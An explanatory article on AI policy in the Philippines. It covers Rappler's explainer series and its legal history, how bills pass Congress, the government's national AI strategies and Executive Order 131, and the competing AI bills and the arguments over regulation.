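# Gelo Gonzales on Philippine AI regulation, bills and national AI strategy

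## Gelo Gonzales, his reporting and how Philippine bills become law

Gelo Gonzales is the technology editor of Rappler, a news site based in Metro Manila. Between February and June 2026, Rappler published a series of background articles on artificial intelligence policy in the Philippines. They cover the government's AI research programme and the bills then before Congress on AI, social media and disinformation, and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that imitate a real person). The Philippine Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with more than 300 members and a Senate with 24. The current Congress, the 20th, sits from July 2025 to 2028. Its members had filed about 40 House bills and 7 Senate bills on AI by early June 2026, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026).

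Gelo Gonzales's first job in publishing was at a video game magazine, according to Rappler's *About Gelo Gonzales*. He also spent seven years as a writer and editor at the publisher Summit Media and its men's site FHM.com.ph, covering cars, basketball, gadgets and video games. He joined Rappler in 2016 and has written there about devices, the online platforms that have changed how people live, and newer technologies.

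### Rappler and its legal conflicts with the state

The journalist Maria Ressa, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, founded Rappler with colleagues in 2011, and they launched the site in January 2012. Rappler says its shareholders signed over full editorial and business control to its journalists. Its reporting on killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs" brought it into conflict with his government. The International Center for Journalists' *Key Case Against Maria Ressa and Rappler Comes to an End* counts 23 legal cases against the outlet and its people since 2017.

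One case nearly closed Rappler. In January 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies, ordered it to shut down because a foreign fund, Omidyar Network, had invested in it through depositary receipts. The constitution reserves ownership of mass media to Filipinos. Rappler answered that such receipts give no ownership and that the country's biggest media companies use them too. The Supreme Court declared the case closed in a resolution of 20 January 2026 (Divina, 2026, *SC declares Rappler's 2018 shutdown case "closed and terminated"*). The Solicitor General, the government's lawyer, had given up the appeal. Rappler learned of the decision only on 24 March, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The Philippine Supreme Court closes case*, an account by Ressa's lawyers.

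The other big case directly concerns a speech law, the one on cyber libel. Businessman Wilfredo Keng sued over an article Rappler published in 2012, before that law existed. The court applied the law anyway by treating a 2014 typo correction as a new publication, CBS News reported. Ressa and a former researcher, Reynaldo Santos Jr., face up to six years and nine months in prison. The Solicitor General has since recommended their acquittal, according to Asia Sentinel's *Philippine Court Erases Final Duterte Bid to Crush Journalist Ressa*. That does not bind the judges, and the appeal was still before the Supreme Court in April 2026. Bulatlat's *SC decision on Rappler case another victory for press freedom* (2026) lists this as the only case left. ICFJ also mentions separate criminal proceedings against Ressa.

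This background affects how to read Rappler's coverage of disinformation bills. Several of the bills would create new speech offences with prison terms, and if they passed, a prosecutor could one day use them against Rappler.

Rappler also has reasons to want some of these bills. In early 2024 a fake video with an AI-generated voice showed Ressa promoting Bitcoin. It drew 22,000 views on Facebook within 21 hours, and an advertisement on Microsoft's Bing led readers to a cloned Rappler page that carried it. *Russian scam network circulates Maria Ressa deepfake through Facebook, Microsoft's Bing* (2024) reports that Rappler and the Swedish forensic group Qurium traced the operation to a scam network that appeared to be Russian. One of the pending social media bills, Senate Bill 1441, would make platforms rank accredited news outlets above ordinary users' political posts, which would presumably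 help Rappler. Rappler's interests conflict, so it would be rash to infer its editorial position from them.

### The explainers and who wrote them

In order of date, the five pieces are:

- 26 February 2026: *What is NAICRI*, on the science department's new National AI Center for Research and Innovation.
- 13 March 2026: *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?*, on an expert advisory body that several bills would create.
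- 19 May 2026: *How Congress is looking to regulate deepfakes*, on 11 House bills and 2 Senate bills.
- 23 May 2026: *Congress wants to regulate social media. Here's what's on the table*, which takes in the disinformation bills.
- 6 June 2026: *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines*, on the AI bills as a group.

Rappler introduced the June article as the next step after its coverage of social media, deepfakes and disinformation, so at least the later articles form a series.

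None of the five articles has a confirmed byline by Gonzales, so they can be attributed only to Rappler. Four were reposted on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the fifth on the site of a data protection network. Neither site names a reporter, and MEXC credits all its Rappler reposts to "Rappler". There is also no known signed opinion piece by Gonzales on AI law. He may well have written, assigned or edited some of the articles, since their subjects fall within a technology editor's beat, but that is a guess from his job title. Even a byline would not fully show who shaped an article, because under Rappler's published standards, reporters verify the details and editors then review, polish and approve the text.

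### What the form reveals about a writer's views

Four of the five articles are round-ups of bills. The deepfake piece is the clearest example. Rappler names all 13 bills at the start, then groups their provisions by what they would do: require consent, exempt satire and news, force disclosure, define malicious use, or assign agencies to enforce the rules. It quotes one or two bills under each heading. The last section covers unusual proposals, such as a bill that would let Filipinos register their own face as a trademark. The social media piece has the same structure but also counts the bills by subject. The largest group, on fake news and false content, has 17 House bills and 5 Senate bills. The piece's stated aim is to give readers a "baseline picture". The February article on the research centre is closer to ordinary news because it focuses on a launch event and what officials said there.

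Judgments are rare in these texts. The most quotable one is in the Council explainer: "Too much regulation risks choking innovation, so guardrails must be thoughtful." This may only explain the drafters' reasoning, since it directly follows a quotation from the bill about balancing regulation and consumer protection, though it sounds like an editorial position when read alone. The deepfake explainer points out that the trademark bill does not state what anyone would gain by registering, a criticism of the drafting that a supporter of deepfake laws could make as easily as an opponent.

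The choice of subject shows that the newsroom thought these bills important enough to read and sort, and the "novel aspects" heading shows what it found unusual. Neither amounts to support or opposition, and nothing in the five pieces is evidence of what Gonzales himself thinks about regulating AI.

Rappler's choice of whom to quote is a little more telling, but it mostly reflects the limits of the format. Apart from the bills, the deepfake piece quotes only Angel Aquino, an actress whose likeness appeared in deepfake pornography, and Senator Risa Hontiveros, who warned of the scale of such abuse. It does not quote a free-speech lawyer or a platform company. The social media piece quotes nobody outside the bills. It reports that House Bill 4786 would require platforms to obtain a franchise from Congress, but not whether anyone considers that lawful or likely, so readers have to find objections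 in other sources.

Rappler publishes arguments about AI law under the names of the people making them. It put the tag "[OPINION]" in the headline of *Disinformation in PH* (2025), a piece on whether the country needs European-style rules. In *AI has transformed from an interesting tech toy*, also published by Rappler, the law professor Emerson Bañez suggested that Congress could pay for a public alternative to corporate AI systems. Rappler's *Movers' Code of Ethics*, written for its volunteer citizen journalists, confines personal commentary to opinion pieces. The code does not cover staff, but the explainers read as if their writers followed much the same rule.

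A round-up also makes a bill that a committee is actively redrafting look the same as one that its author filed and never pursued. Readers need to know how a bill moves through Congress to tell them apart.

### From filing to the President's signature

Any member of either chamber can file a bill, which then gets a number. Some members file bills before Congress opens. The Philippine House of Representatives' *HB-00013* (2025) lists one of the bills for a Council on AI as filed on 30 June 2025 and pending since 29 July. The 20th Congress opened on 28 July, according to the Foundation for Media Alternatives' *Regulating Risk*. At first reading, a clerk reads out the bill's number and title, and the chamber refers it to a committee. House bills on AI and deepfakes commonly go to the Committee on Information and Communications Technology, chaired in this Congress by Migz Villafuerte, according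 to Manila Bulletin's *Bicol solons back PBBM's call for AI regulatory framework* (2025).

Committees decide the fate of most bills, usually by not taking them up. When a chairman wants to act on a subject, the committee holds hearings and may set up a technical working group, a small body that reviews the competing bills and merges them. Congress had scheduled such a meeting on the Council bills and similar AI bills for 12 March 2026, the day before Rappler's explainer on the Council appeared. The aim is a substitute bill, a single text that replaces the bills it draws on, which the committee sends to the full chamber with a report.

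At second reading, members debate the bill, amend it and vote. At third reading, they vote on the final text by roll call and can no longer change it. The constitution requires the three readings to fall on separate days and members to have printed copies three days before the final vote. The President can lift both requirements by certifying that the country needs the bill immediately to meet a calamity or emergency. In 2025, as the 19th Congress was running out of time, Dan Fernandez, then chair of the House public order committee, wanted President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. to certify bills against disinformation, ABS-CBN reported.

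The bill then goes through the same stages in the other chamber, unless that chamber has been working on its own version. If the two texts differ, a conference committee of members from both chambers writes a compromise, which each chamber has to approve. The President can sign or veto the result. If he does neither within 30 days, it becomes law. Two thirds of the members of each chamber can override a veto.

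The president can still veto a bill that both chambers have passed, as Duterte did in April 2022 with one that would have made social media users register their legal identities and phone numbers. His spokesperson said the measure needed more thorough study, according to Reuters' *Philippine president vetoes bill seeking to tackle social media abuse* (2022). House Bill 8603, one of the bills in Rappler's social media round-up, revives the idea in the present Congress.

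### Why there are dozens of bills and few laws

A member may file any number of bills, and each one puts its author on record on a subject that voters have heard about. Duplication carries little penalty, since members whose bills are merged usually share the credit for the substitute. Manila Bulletin's *Digital, health-centric bills fill Tan's legislative portfolio* (2025) reported that Keith Micah Tan, a congressman from Quezon province, filed five technology bills at the start of the 20th Congress, House Bills 657 to 661, including two on AI. By late May 2026 Rappler was citing a House Bill 9078, so House members had filed more than 9,000 bills in under eleven months. The 40 on AI are a small share of that total.

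Many of these bills are also new filings of older proposals. Every pending bill lapses when a Congress ends, and its author must refile it and start again from first reading. In October 2023 Lani Mercado-Revilla, Bryan Revilla and Ramon Jolo Revilla III filed a bill to penalise harmful deepfakes. It went to committee that November and stayed there, according to the record in the Senate of the Philippines' *House Bill No. 9425* (2023). The same three filed House Bill 250 in the present Congress, the Philippine House of Representatives' *Deepfake Accountability and Transparency Act*. A July 2024 bill, which the tracking service Digital Policy Alert lists as House Bill 10567, had the same short title, and House Bill 7903 now has it too. The Council on AI has a similar history. Tan proposed one in May 2023, and that bill was still pending a year later, according to GMA News' *Congress urged to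 pass national AI policy*.

Committee approval does not guarantee that a bill will become law either. In the 19th Congress, a House committee approved Tan's bill on the fair use of social media in elections, which he called the first of its kind, Cruz reported in *House panel approves bill on social media regulation during elections*. In 2025, Tan filed another bill on the subject, House Bill 657.

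A place on the common legislative agenda is a better sign of a bill's prospects than the number of its versions. The President and the leaders of Congress agree on this list of bills in a joint council, the Legislative-Executive Development Advisory Council (LEDAC). The version dated 6 August (LEDAC, 2026) has 32 priority bills, 25 others and 3 already enacted, none of the three about technology. A bill on children's safety on social media is among the 32, while a bill against false information in digital media and another on social media and AI in elections are among the 25. The agenda includes no deepfake bill and no general bill to regulate AI, but it does include a National AI Development Plan Bill, the only item under "Other Upcoming Priority" at the bottom.

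## The national AI strategy and the case for building capacity first

The executive branch has moved faster on AI than Congress, mostly by publishing plans. Four departments have produced five since 2021. All five are based on the view that the country gains most from AI if it first builds skills, computing power and research, and gets its agencies to work together. President Marcos described the approach as "leveraging AI as an engine for development" when he launched a schools programme, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Marcos says AI will be key to preparing Filipinos for future jobs*. Regulation is one item among several in the first four plans, but the fifth, which Marcos adopted in November 2026, is mainly about governance.

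### The trade department's roadmaps

*DTI eyes PH as AI powerhouse in region* (Crismundo, 2021) reported that the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) launched the first roadmap on 5 May 2021, making the Philippines one of the first 50 countries with a national AI strategy. In a launch speech that DTI published, the trade secretary, Ramon Lopez, said the country could process data for the rest of the world, as a better-paid successor to its call centres and other outsourced office work. He cited an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that AI could raise Philippine GDP by 12%, or $92 billion, by 2030.

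That figure estimates what AI might be worth to the economy, and Lopez did not say how much of the gain would depend on the roadmap. It also predates ChatGPT by about two years.

The roadmap had 42 "strategic tasks" covering infrastructure, research, the workforce and regulation, according to Ibañez (2021). The most prominent was to create a national centre for AI research, run by private companies, where small firms could use scientists and equipment instead of setting up their own laboratories. Christopher Monterola, who helped DTI prepare the roadmap with fellow data scientist Erika Legara, suggested judging it by internet speed, innovation and education rankings, employment and the number of new businesses built on AI. Only the last measure is specific to AI. Lopez told Filipinos to see the fear of mass unemployment as an opportunity, saying better work would replace what AI took over.

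DTI launched the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0) on 3 July 2024. DTI (2024) presented generative AI and a stronger emphasis on ethics and governance as the main additions. The roadmap has seven broad goals and thirty tasks. Its fourth heading changed from "Regulation" in 2021 to "AI Governance and Ethics", according to *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. The roadmap calls for a committee of ethics experts to oversee the use of AI, check compliance and advise on regulation. It also lists legal uncertainty about intellectual property and deepfakes among the barriers to adoption, so it treats missing rules as a problem for business although it was written to promote the industry.

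The research centre was launched with the second roadmap, three years after the first roadmap proposed it. DTI named it the Center for AI Research and put Legara in charge. The planning agency NEDA, now the Department of Economy, Planning and Development (DEPDev), welcomed both launches (NEDA, 2024). There is no known article by Gonzales on either roadmap.

### The science department's strategy

The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) then wrote its own strategy. Marcos had asked the department in March 2025 to lead a think tank on AI, and in May he approved the resulting National AI Strategy for the Philippines (NAIS-PH). It covers five areas: infrastructure, workforce, innovation, data governance and policy, and deployment, according to *PBBM*, a release from the Presidential Communications Office (PCO). AI is supposed to support "inclusive innovation", better government and competitive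 industries by 2028.

In a speech that April, the science secretary, Renato Solidum, had promised a 26-fold increase in high-performance computing power by 2028, with a national computing centre and smaller regional sites (DOST, 2025). He also wanted people to plan how they would use AI at work before they enrolled in a course, since many trainees do not finish.

### NAICRI and Rappler's account of it

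DOST is carrying out this strategy mainly through the National AI Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI), launched on 26 February 2026. Rappler's explainer describes a programme to "harmonize" the country's AI work. Solidum complained that earlier projects had been useful but separate, each with its own data, equipment and funding. Harmonising them means sharing computers, combining datasets that agencies had kept apart, such as hazard maps and farm data, and helping finished research reach users, not aligning laws or supervising companies.

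Rappler reports that the centre will draw on part of a P2.6 billion (roughly $42 million) budget for AI projects, which the article describes as "relatively meager resources". Franz de Leon, who heads the DOST institute that runs NAICRI, said World Bank grants might add to it. He said he would buy hardware slowly because servers bought all at once could be out of date in two or three years. Solidum said the problems include shortages of skills and computing power, and governance that lags behind the technology. The article's only example of a governance problem is paper-based transactions.

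DOST's own pages support most of this. DOST-ASTI's *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026) gives the centre three functions: coordinating research, providing shared computing, and offering AI tools that other agencies can adopt. The differences are in the details:

- Rappler calls the projects on show "already operational". For several of them this is too generous. DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes* describes the traffic-monitoring system as a prototype still collecting data, with a pilot planned for the programme's second year.
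- In Rappler's account, the research programme ACABAI is one of three pillars holding up NAICRI. DOST has it the other way round and says it established NAICRI under ACABAI.
- The weather system that cuts forecasting time from three hours to 15 minutes is a joint project with Atmo, an American company, as DOST-ASTI states. Rappler does not mention Atmo, although dependence on foreign suppliers is one of the things NAICRI is meant to reduce.

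The bigger omission is what other departments had already done, which is important in an article about ending fragmentation. Rappler quotes three people, Solidum, de Leon and Legara, and identifies Legara only by her post at the Center for AI Research. It does not mention that DTI had launched that centre less than two years earlier as the national hub for AI research, or that DTI had published two strategies before DOST's. Nobody in the piece questions whether a second national centre will reduce the duplication.

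So far the harmonising has also happened mostly inside DOST. The data programme connects DOST's own agencies and regional offices, and the four institutes in ACABAI all belong to the department. Solidum wants the arrangement to outlast any "single administration", according to *AI, data-driven governance lead discussions at DOST ASTICON 2026* (2026). But neither Rappler nor DOST's launch page cites a law establishing NAICRI, and without one a later government could cut or reorganise it fairly easily after Marcos's term ends in June 2028.

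### Who leads now

The DTI and DOST strategies overlap considerably but have different purposes. DTI's roadmaps are industrial policy, aimed at investment and competitive companies, while DOST's strategy focuses more on public research and computing. It is unclear whether DOST has taken over from DTI. DOST's NAIS-PH has the President's explicit approval, and DOST lists DTI as one of eight institutions that carry it out. However, a Philippine contact submitted DTI's older roadmap, NAISR 2.0, to the OECD's database in April 2026, with DTI as the responsible body, so the government was still presenting it as policy almost a year after Marcos approved NAIS-PH.

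In September 2026 a third department, the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), launched its own plan, an infrastructure masterplan for 2026 to 2033 that Marcos also approved. It calls for $34.4 billion in public and private investment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT rolls out 8-year AI infra roadmap, eyes $34.4-billion investments* (2026).

Business leaders who advise the President had told him in August that the country had a strategy and needed to carry it out. Esguerra (2026) reported in *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce* that they proposed a task force to act as the single coordinating body.

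On 12 November 2026, Marcos settled who leads on AI, at least on paper. His Executive Order 131 created a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports directly to him, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy, infra* (2026). The Executive Secretary, the President's most senior aide, chairs it, and the head of DEPDev is vice chair, so DTI, DOST and DICT work under a body that none of them leads. The council coordinates government agencies and is separate from the Philippine Council on AI proposed in pending bills.

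### DEPDev's governance framework

The same order adopted the AI governance framework that DEPDev had been preparing. In February 2025, when the agency was still called NEDA, its *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named "fragmented governance frameworks" as an obstacle, along with weak infrastructure and a lack of expertise. In late April 2026, DEPDev expected to finish the framework within two months, according to *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (2026). *AI governance framework coming* reported that by September the planning secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, was calling it "already done, more or less" and waiting for a slot in the President's schedule. Marcos adopted it more than four months after the original deadline.

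Officials described the draft mainly by its aims. Undersecretary Rosemarie Edillon said it would protect national sovereignty, privacy and human dignity while leaving room for research. Balisacan spoke of "unnecessary risk" and misuse without listing specific dangers. He was more concrete about the government's own use of AI. DEPDev argued that people must keep oversight and remain accountable when agencies rely on AI to monitor public programmes or support decisions (Lopez, 2026, *DEPDev chief warns against blind reliance on AI in gov't*).

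The adopted version has four parts: ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a "risk-based policy toolkit", and the resources needed to apply them. The palace press officer, Claire Castro, said the President wanted a single direction and enough safeguards to keep public trust (Docot, *Castro*, 2026). The council will coordinate and supervise the framework and the government's other AI initiatives (Europa Press, *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA*, 2026).

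### Do strategies without laws achieve anything?

Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, made the main case against the government's approach in Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance* (2025). By early 2025 the country had two roadmaps, but no AI law and no regulatory policy from the executive. The roadmaps gave people no grounds to appeal a decision such as a loan rejection. Enriquez also warned that if agencies issued their own rules without a law or presidential order, their mandates would overlap and confuse companies trying to comply. A year later, the lawyers Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan still found the government's efforts "scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates" in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (2026).

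Executive Order 131 partly addresses this by providing one body to settle disputes between departments. But an executive order mainly directs the government. It cannot create new crimes, and the next president can revoke it. Imposing binding duties on private companies, with penalties for violations, still requires an act of Congress.

Supporters of building capacity first reply that there is not yet much to regulate. In *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Ferrer (2026) argued that the bills in Congress are aimed at an AI economy the Philippines does not have, while the outsourcing industry it does have faces displacement. A stronger reply concerns enforcement, and Enriquez himself provides the evidence that agencies lack technical staff, so harmful practices could continue even after a law banned them.

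This second argument seems right, but it supports a different kind of capacity from the one the plans mostly describe. A privacy regulator that has to inspect a credit-scoring system needs auditors and engineers, which a larger supercomputer at DOST will not provide. Some advocates of building capacity also don't want rules to wait. Legara, who worked on the 2021 roadmap, warned in PIDS's *AI without rules can harm the public, experts warn* that without governance, AI exposes people to "discrimination, misinformation, exclusion". UNDP's *Turning AI into a Force for Competitiveness in the Philippines* also treats governance as part of what the country should build, along with skills and computing shared across Southeast Asia.

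### Which targets can be checked

The target of a 26-fold increase in computing power is hard to verify because DOST's announcements don't give the starting capacity. One of NAICRI's first jobs is a national survey of how much computing the country needs, so DOST set the target before measuring the need. De Leon's cautious approach to buying hardware may be sensible, but it leaves a lot to do by 2028.

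NAISR 2.0 has a clearer goal for research spending. DTI wants this spending, which it put at 0.30% of GDP in 2024, to more than triple to 1%, but its announcement gave no deadline. The DICT secretary, Henry Aguda, expects about 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2028, according to Metrobank's *AI adoption urgency rises as Philippines risks missing growth gains*. Reaching that level will depend heavily on private investors.

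The Philippines rose from 65th to 56th in Oxford Insights' government AI readiness index between 2023 and 2024, before Marcos approved NAIS-PH. But it scored 0.28 out of 1 in the OECD's 2025 digital government index, below the regional average of 0.37.

The best-documented progress is in training. DOST's core project under ACABAI reached more than 400 researchers, officials and small-business staff in its first year, some of them through introductory sessions. Ferrer puts the outsourcing workforce at 1.57 million in 2023, so training on this scale can do little yet about the job displacement that worries critics of the bills.

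## The AI bills and the dispute over regulation and innovation

Members of Congress disagree about what duties the law should place on companies that build or use AI, and who should enforce them. The roughly 40 House bills and 7 Senate bills in Rappler's June 2026 overview include limits on AI systems, education programmes, labour protections and new public bodies. The different regulators proposed show how little the drafters coordinated. House Bill 7627 would create a Bureau of Artificial Intelligence Systems under DICT, according to the Foundation for Media Alternatives (FMA), a digital rights group. Senate Bill 25 would create a National AI Commission, according to Digital Policy Alert, and House Bill 9582 would create an AI Development Authority attached to DOST, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

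### The Council and the Board

Senate Bill 852 and five House bills propose a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence. Rappler's March explainer on the Council, which MEXC reposted, describes an expert body that would advise the government and help make policy. Five of the 13 named seats would go to technical specialists. The other eight would cover ethics, social science, psychology, public health, security, law and human rights, with one seat for a representative of ordinary citizens. The President could appoint more experts. No seat is set aside for labour or business, although the Council's tasks include protecting workers from job losses and helping new business models grow.

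The Council would also assess how AI affects the economy, write a governance framework and a code of ethics for developers, and draw up guidelines on penalties. It would help education agencies "revitalize the teaching of humanities" as well. A separate AI Board would handle enforcement, with power to investigate violations and impose fines.

House Bill 13, by Martin Romualdez, Andrew Julian Romualdez and Jude Acidre, mostly matches this summary. But the bill's text, in the Philippine House of Representatives' record, gives the Council more power than Rappler suggests and the Board less. The Council could issue binding rules against harmful uses of AI and set the limits within which AI systems may operate, which goes well beyond giving advice.

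The Board would consist of the heads of DICT, DOST, DTI, the intellectual property office and the National Privacy Commission, plus the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency. It would have to act unanimously, so any one of the six could block a fine. That includes DTI, which promotes investment. The intelligence agency could block a fine even in a case about surveillance. The bill does not set amounts for the fines.

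According to Rappler, the chambers differ on which department would host the Council, with Senate Bill 852 putting it under DOST and the House bills putting it under DICT. The division is less clear in House Bill 13, which would put the Council under DICT but have DOST run the nominations, write the law's implementing rules and supply the secretariat through one of its agencies.

The explainer also describes DOST's strategy and its research centre, NAICRI, as pillars of "the bill". This is wrong for House Bill 13, which predates NAICRI's launch by eight months and would create a different centre, the National Center for AI Research, under DICT. If House Bill 13 passed unchanged, the country would have three national AI research centres, including DTI's.

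### The five rights

The bills' AI bill of rights would give people claims against those who design or use AI systems. Rappler's descriptions are openly abridged, and House Bill 13 adds some important details:

- **Protection from unsafe systems:** developers must consult affected groups and test a system before releasing it. They must also keep monitoring it afterwards.
- **No algorithmic discrimination:** the protected traits include ethnicity, sex, gender identity, religion, age and disability. The bill calls for an independent evaluation, with results made public "whenever possible".
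- **Privacy:** systems must comply with the Data Privacy Act of 2012 and collect only the data they need.
- **The right to know:** people must receive notice that an AI system is in use, the name of whoever is responsible for it and a clear explanation of its outcomes.
- **The right to a remedy:** Rappler mentions human help when a system fails. House Bill 13 also lets people opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate" and appeal against a decision.

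Rappler notes that the "black box" problem complicates the right to know, since even developers have trouble explaining how a system reached an output. How serious this problem is depends on what counts as an explanation. A company can often list the factors that counted most against an applicant without tracing every step of the calculation. With a complex model, though, the list is an approximation and may not match what the model did.

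House Bill 13 would require explanations in "non-technical terms" but sets no standard of accuracy. If the Board demanded complete explanations, companies could hardly use chatbots at all, while a lax Board might accept any explanation that sounded plausible. A fairly strict standard seems reasonable for decisions such as loans, because lenders can choose models simple enough to explain.

### Job losses

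The House bills are more specific than Senate Bill 852 about workers who lose their jobs to AI. Under House Bill 13, an employer would owe each of these workers at least one month's pay, or one month's pay for each year of service if that is higher. A remaining period of six months or more would count as a full year, so someone earning P25,000 a month after seven years and eight months of service would receive P200,000. The worker could also claim any unemployment benefits due from the state insurance funds, and the labour department would run a Job Displacement Program to help people find new work.

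The Labor Code already sets the same minimum separation pay for private employees dismissed because of redundancy or labour-saving devices. House Bill 13 adds the employment programme and extends the pay to public employees.

No section of the bill stops employers from making decisions based only on AI outputs, although its explanatory note claims that it does. The closest provision lets employers adopt AI if they write a policy on its use.

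### What might choke innovation

Rappler warns that too much regulation "risks choking innovation" but gives no evidence, such as a company that delayed a product or a country where similar rules reduced investment. As a general claim, the warning is hard to dispute because "too much" already implies harm. It comments on a clause in House Bill 13 that relies on a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products on real customers for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

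Vague offences like the one in House Bill 13 seem likelier to put off investors than the sheer number of duties. Under the bill, anyone who knowingly uses an AI system that causes "unnecessary, unjustifiable and indiscriminate" damage could go to prison for six months to six years. If a company did it, the responsible directors or officers would serve the sentence. A small company can budget for a required test more easily than it can plan around a prison term that depends on how a judge interprets those words.

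### The case for a law built on rights

Migz and Luigi Villafuerte, congressmen from Camarines Sur and sponsors of House Bill 2827, want the law to start from rights. In October 2025, Migz Villafuerte listed privacy violations, biased algorithms, job displacement and disinformation among the dangers of AI, Manila Bulletin reported. In January, the two argued that Congress could best support the President's AI strategy by passing the AI bill of rights, according to Manila Bulletin (2026). Migz Villafuerte chairs the committee that handles the House bills, which gives him some influence over them.

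General rights would give people the same claim to an explanation and an appeal whether an algorithm turned them down for a loan, a job or medical treatment, and they would not first have to work out which agency is in charge. The rights would also apply to uses of AI that legislators had not thought to list.

House Bill 13 shows how this approach can fail. Its criminal penalties apply only to a short list of prohibited acts, so enforcement of the five rights would mostly depend on fines from a Board that must act unanimously. The bill names the Commission on Human Rights among 16 agencies that would carry out AI policy but gives it no seat on the Board.

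### The case for regulating by risk

Javier Miguel Benitez, a congressman from Negros Occidental, leads the House working group that is merging the AI bills. "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk," he told a business summit on 30 June, according to The Manila Times. He argued that a credible AI law would help Philippine companies. His draft would set up a Philippine AI Commission under DICT in phases, and the Commission could use its powers only after meeting readiness requirements.

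The shortage of qualified regulators is the best argument for this design. Tupaz and colleagues point out that Southeast Asian governments have so far been better at defining guardrails than at building the staff and systems to enforce them. An agency with only a few auditors would do more good by examining systems that decide on loans and jobs than by collecting paperwork on every chatbot.

However, a risk-based law is only as good as its list of high-risk systems. The readiness requirements also carry a danger, because the Commission's powers might never take effect if Congress didn't fund it properly.

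### The charge of copying Europe

Ferrer argues that Congress is "copying the wrong homework". He says the EU wrote its AI Act for places that develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems, while Filipinos mostly use systems built elsewhere, so the harm arrives "through deployment". He cites an International Labour Organization estimate that 89% of outsourcing jobs face a high risk of automation, in a sector that produces 7.4% of GDP. The estimate measures exposure to automation, not expected job losses.

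This criticism applies to some bills more than others. Senate Bill 25 comes closest to the European model. It sorts AI systems into three risk levels and requires high-risk systems to pass an algorithmic impact assessment, a privacy review and sustainability screening before use. It also covers artificial superintelligence, although no Philippine company is close to building it.

House Bill 13 has no risk levels. Much of its bill of rights repeats the wording of the White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Its ban on manipulative AI closely follows the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

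The bill's ban on "social scoring" shows how borrowing from European law can go wrong. The European ban targets systems that rate people by their behaviour or character when the rating leads to bad treatment. House Bill 13 defines social scoring as rating a person's "level of influence" based on followers, friends and posts. Read literally, the bill would outlaw software that helps advertisers choose influencers and miss most of what the European rule is meant to stop.

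Still, Ferrer's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. The EU Act has many rules for those who use AI, including in hiring and credit, and most EU countries do not build frontier models either. The Act's duties on model developers would be harder for the Philippines to enforce, but rules on loan decisions make as much sense there as in Portugal. Ferrer also doesn't rule out a bill of rights. In August he and a co-author discussed how to make the five rights in House Bills 2827 and 3195 work in a "downstream" country, one that mainly uses AI built elsewhere (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026, *From principles to practice*).

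### Older laws and public AI

Some critics doubt that the country needs a new AI law. Ligot (2025), in *Stop Writing New AI Laws. Amend the Old Ones*, complained that Congress tends to pass "new, shiny laws" instead of strengthening existing ones. The overlap between House Bill 13 and the Labor Code supports his argument. So does the Data Privacy Act, which already entitles people to information about automated processing when it is the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects them. Amending that Act to add a right of appeal would be quicker than creating a commission, although it would do little about harms that don't involve personal data.

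Bañez's proposal for publicly funded AI addresses the separate problem of who controls the technology. Writing about the previous Congress's bills, he argued that AI is not neutral, citing the leadership struggle at OpenAI and lawsuits over the data behind ChatGPT. Regulation can restrain AI companies, but it leaves the country dependent on them. A public system would give schools and agencies an alternative whose terms Filipinos could set. The obvious objection is cost, since the P2.6 billion budget that NAICRI shares is small compared with what private developers spend.

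Bañez also warned that bills might define AI badly, and blamed this more on the industry's exaggerated promises than on Congress. House Bill 13 defines AI as the simulation of human intelligence in machines "programmed to think like humans", which could lead to long arguments over whether ordinary statistical software counts as AI.

### The House substitute bill

Benitez's working group has merged 26 bills, three resolutions and a privilege speech into one draft. The draft has the same short title as House Bill 13, the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act, and keeps a bill of rights. It would also ban AI-generated abuse imagery and AI-enabled vote manipulation. Benitez says his team compared foreign laws without copying them.

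Most of what is publicly known about the bill's rules comes from *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), a Philstar article of 14 July about a meeting with about 60 officials, company representatives, academics and activists. The article is labelled a contributed story, so it apparently came from outside the newsroom, and it is favourable to the bill. According to the article, the draft has more provisions for building AI than for restricting it, including money to give Filipino researchers access to computing. This is a small step towards Bañez's idea, though paying for computing is not the same as building a public system.

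The anoni.net community describes the July provisions in *A civil society map of AI risks in the Philippines* (2026). Only high-risk systems, those that decide on loans, jobs and health, would need registration and safety checks, and startups could test new products in a sandbox. Employers could not dismiss a Filipino by algorithm alone. Before AI displaced workers, employers would have to provide retraining and 60 days' notice, twice the one month that the Labor Code requires for redundancies.

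The same article summarises a report that FMA published on 30 October, based on two workshops with activists, academics, journalists and lawyers. FMA compared seven of the House bills against nine criteria. It found some inconsistent about which systems must register, and thought their high-risk categories missed harms that workshop participants had seen. It wants the law to name systems that affect children, grade students or workers, or reject applications for jobs, loans or services.

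FMA also disagrees with Ferrer about who should be responsible. It would place accountability first on the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, and require them to register a local representative before operating in the country. This would give Filipinos someone to sue when the fault lies in a foreign model, which a rule on local users alone can't do. But it depends on foreign companies valuing the Philippine market enough to comply.

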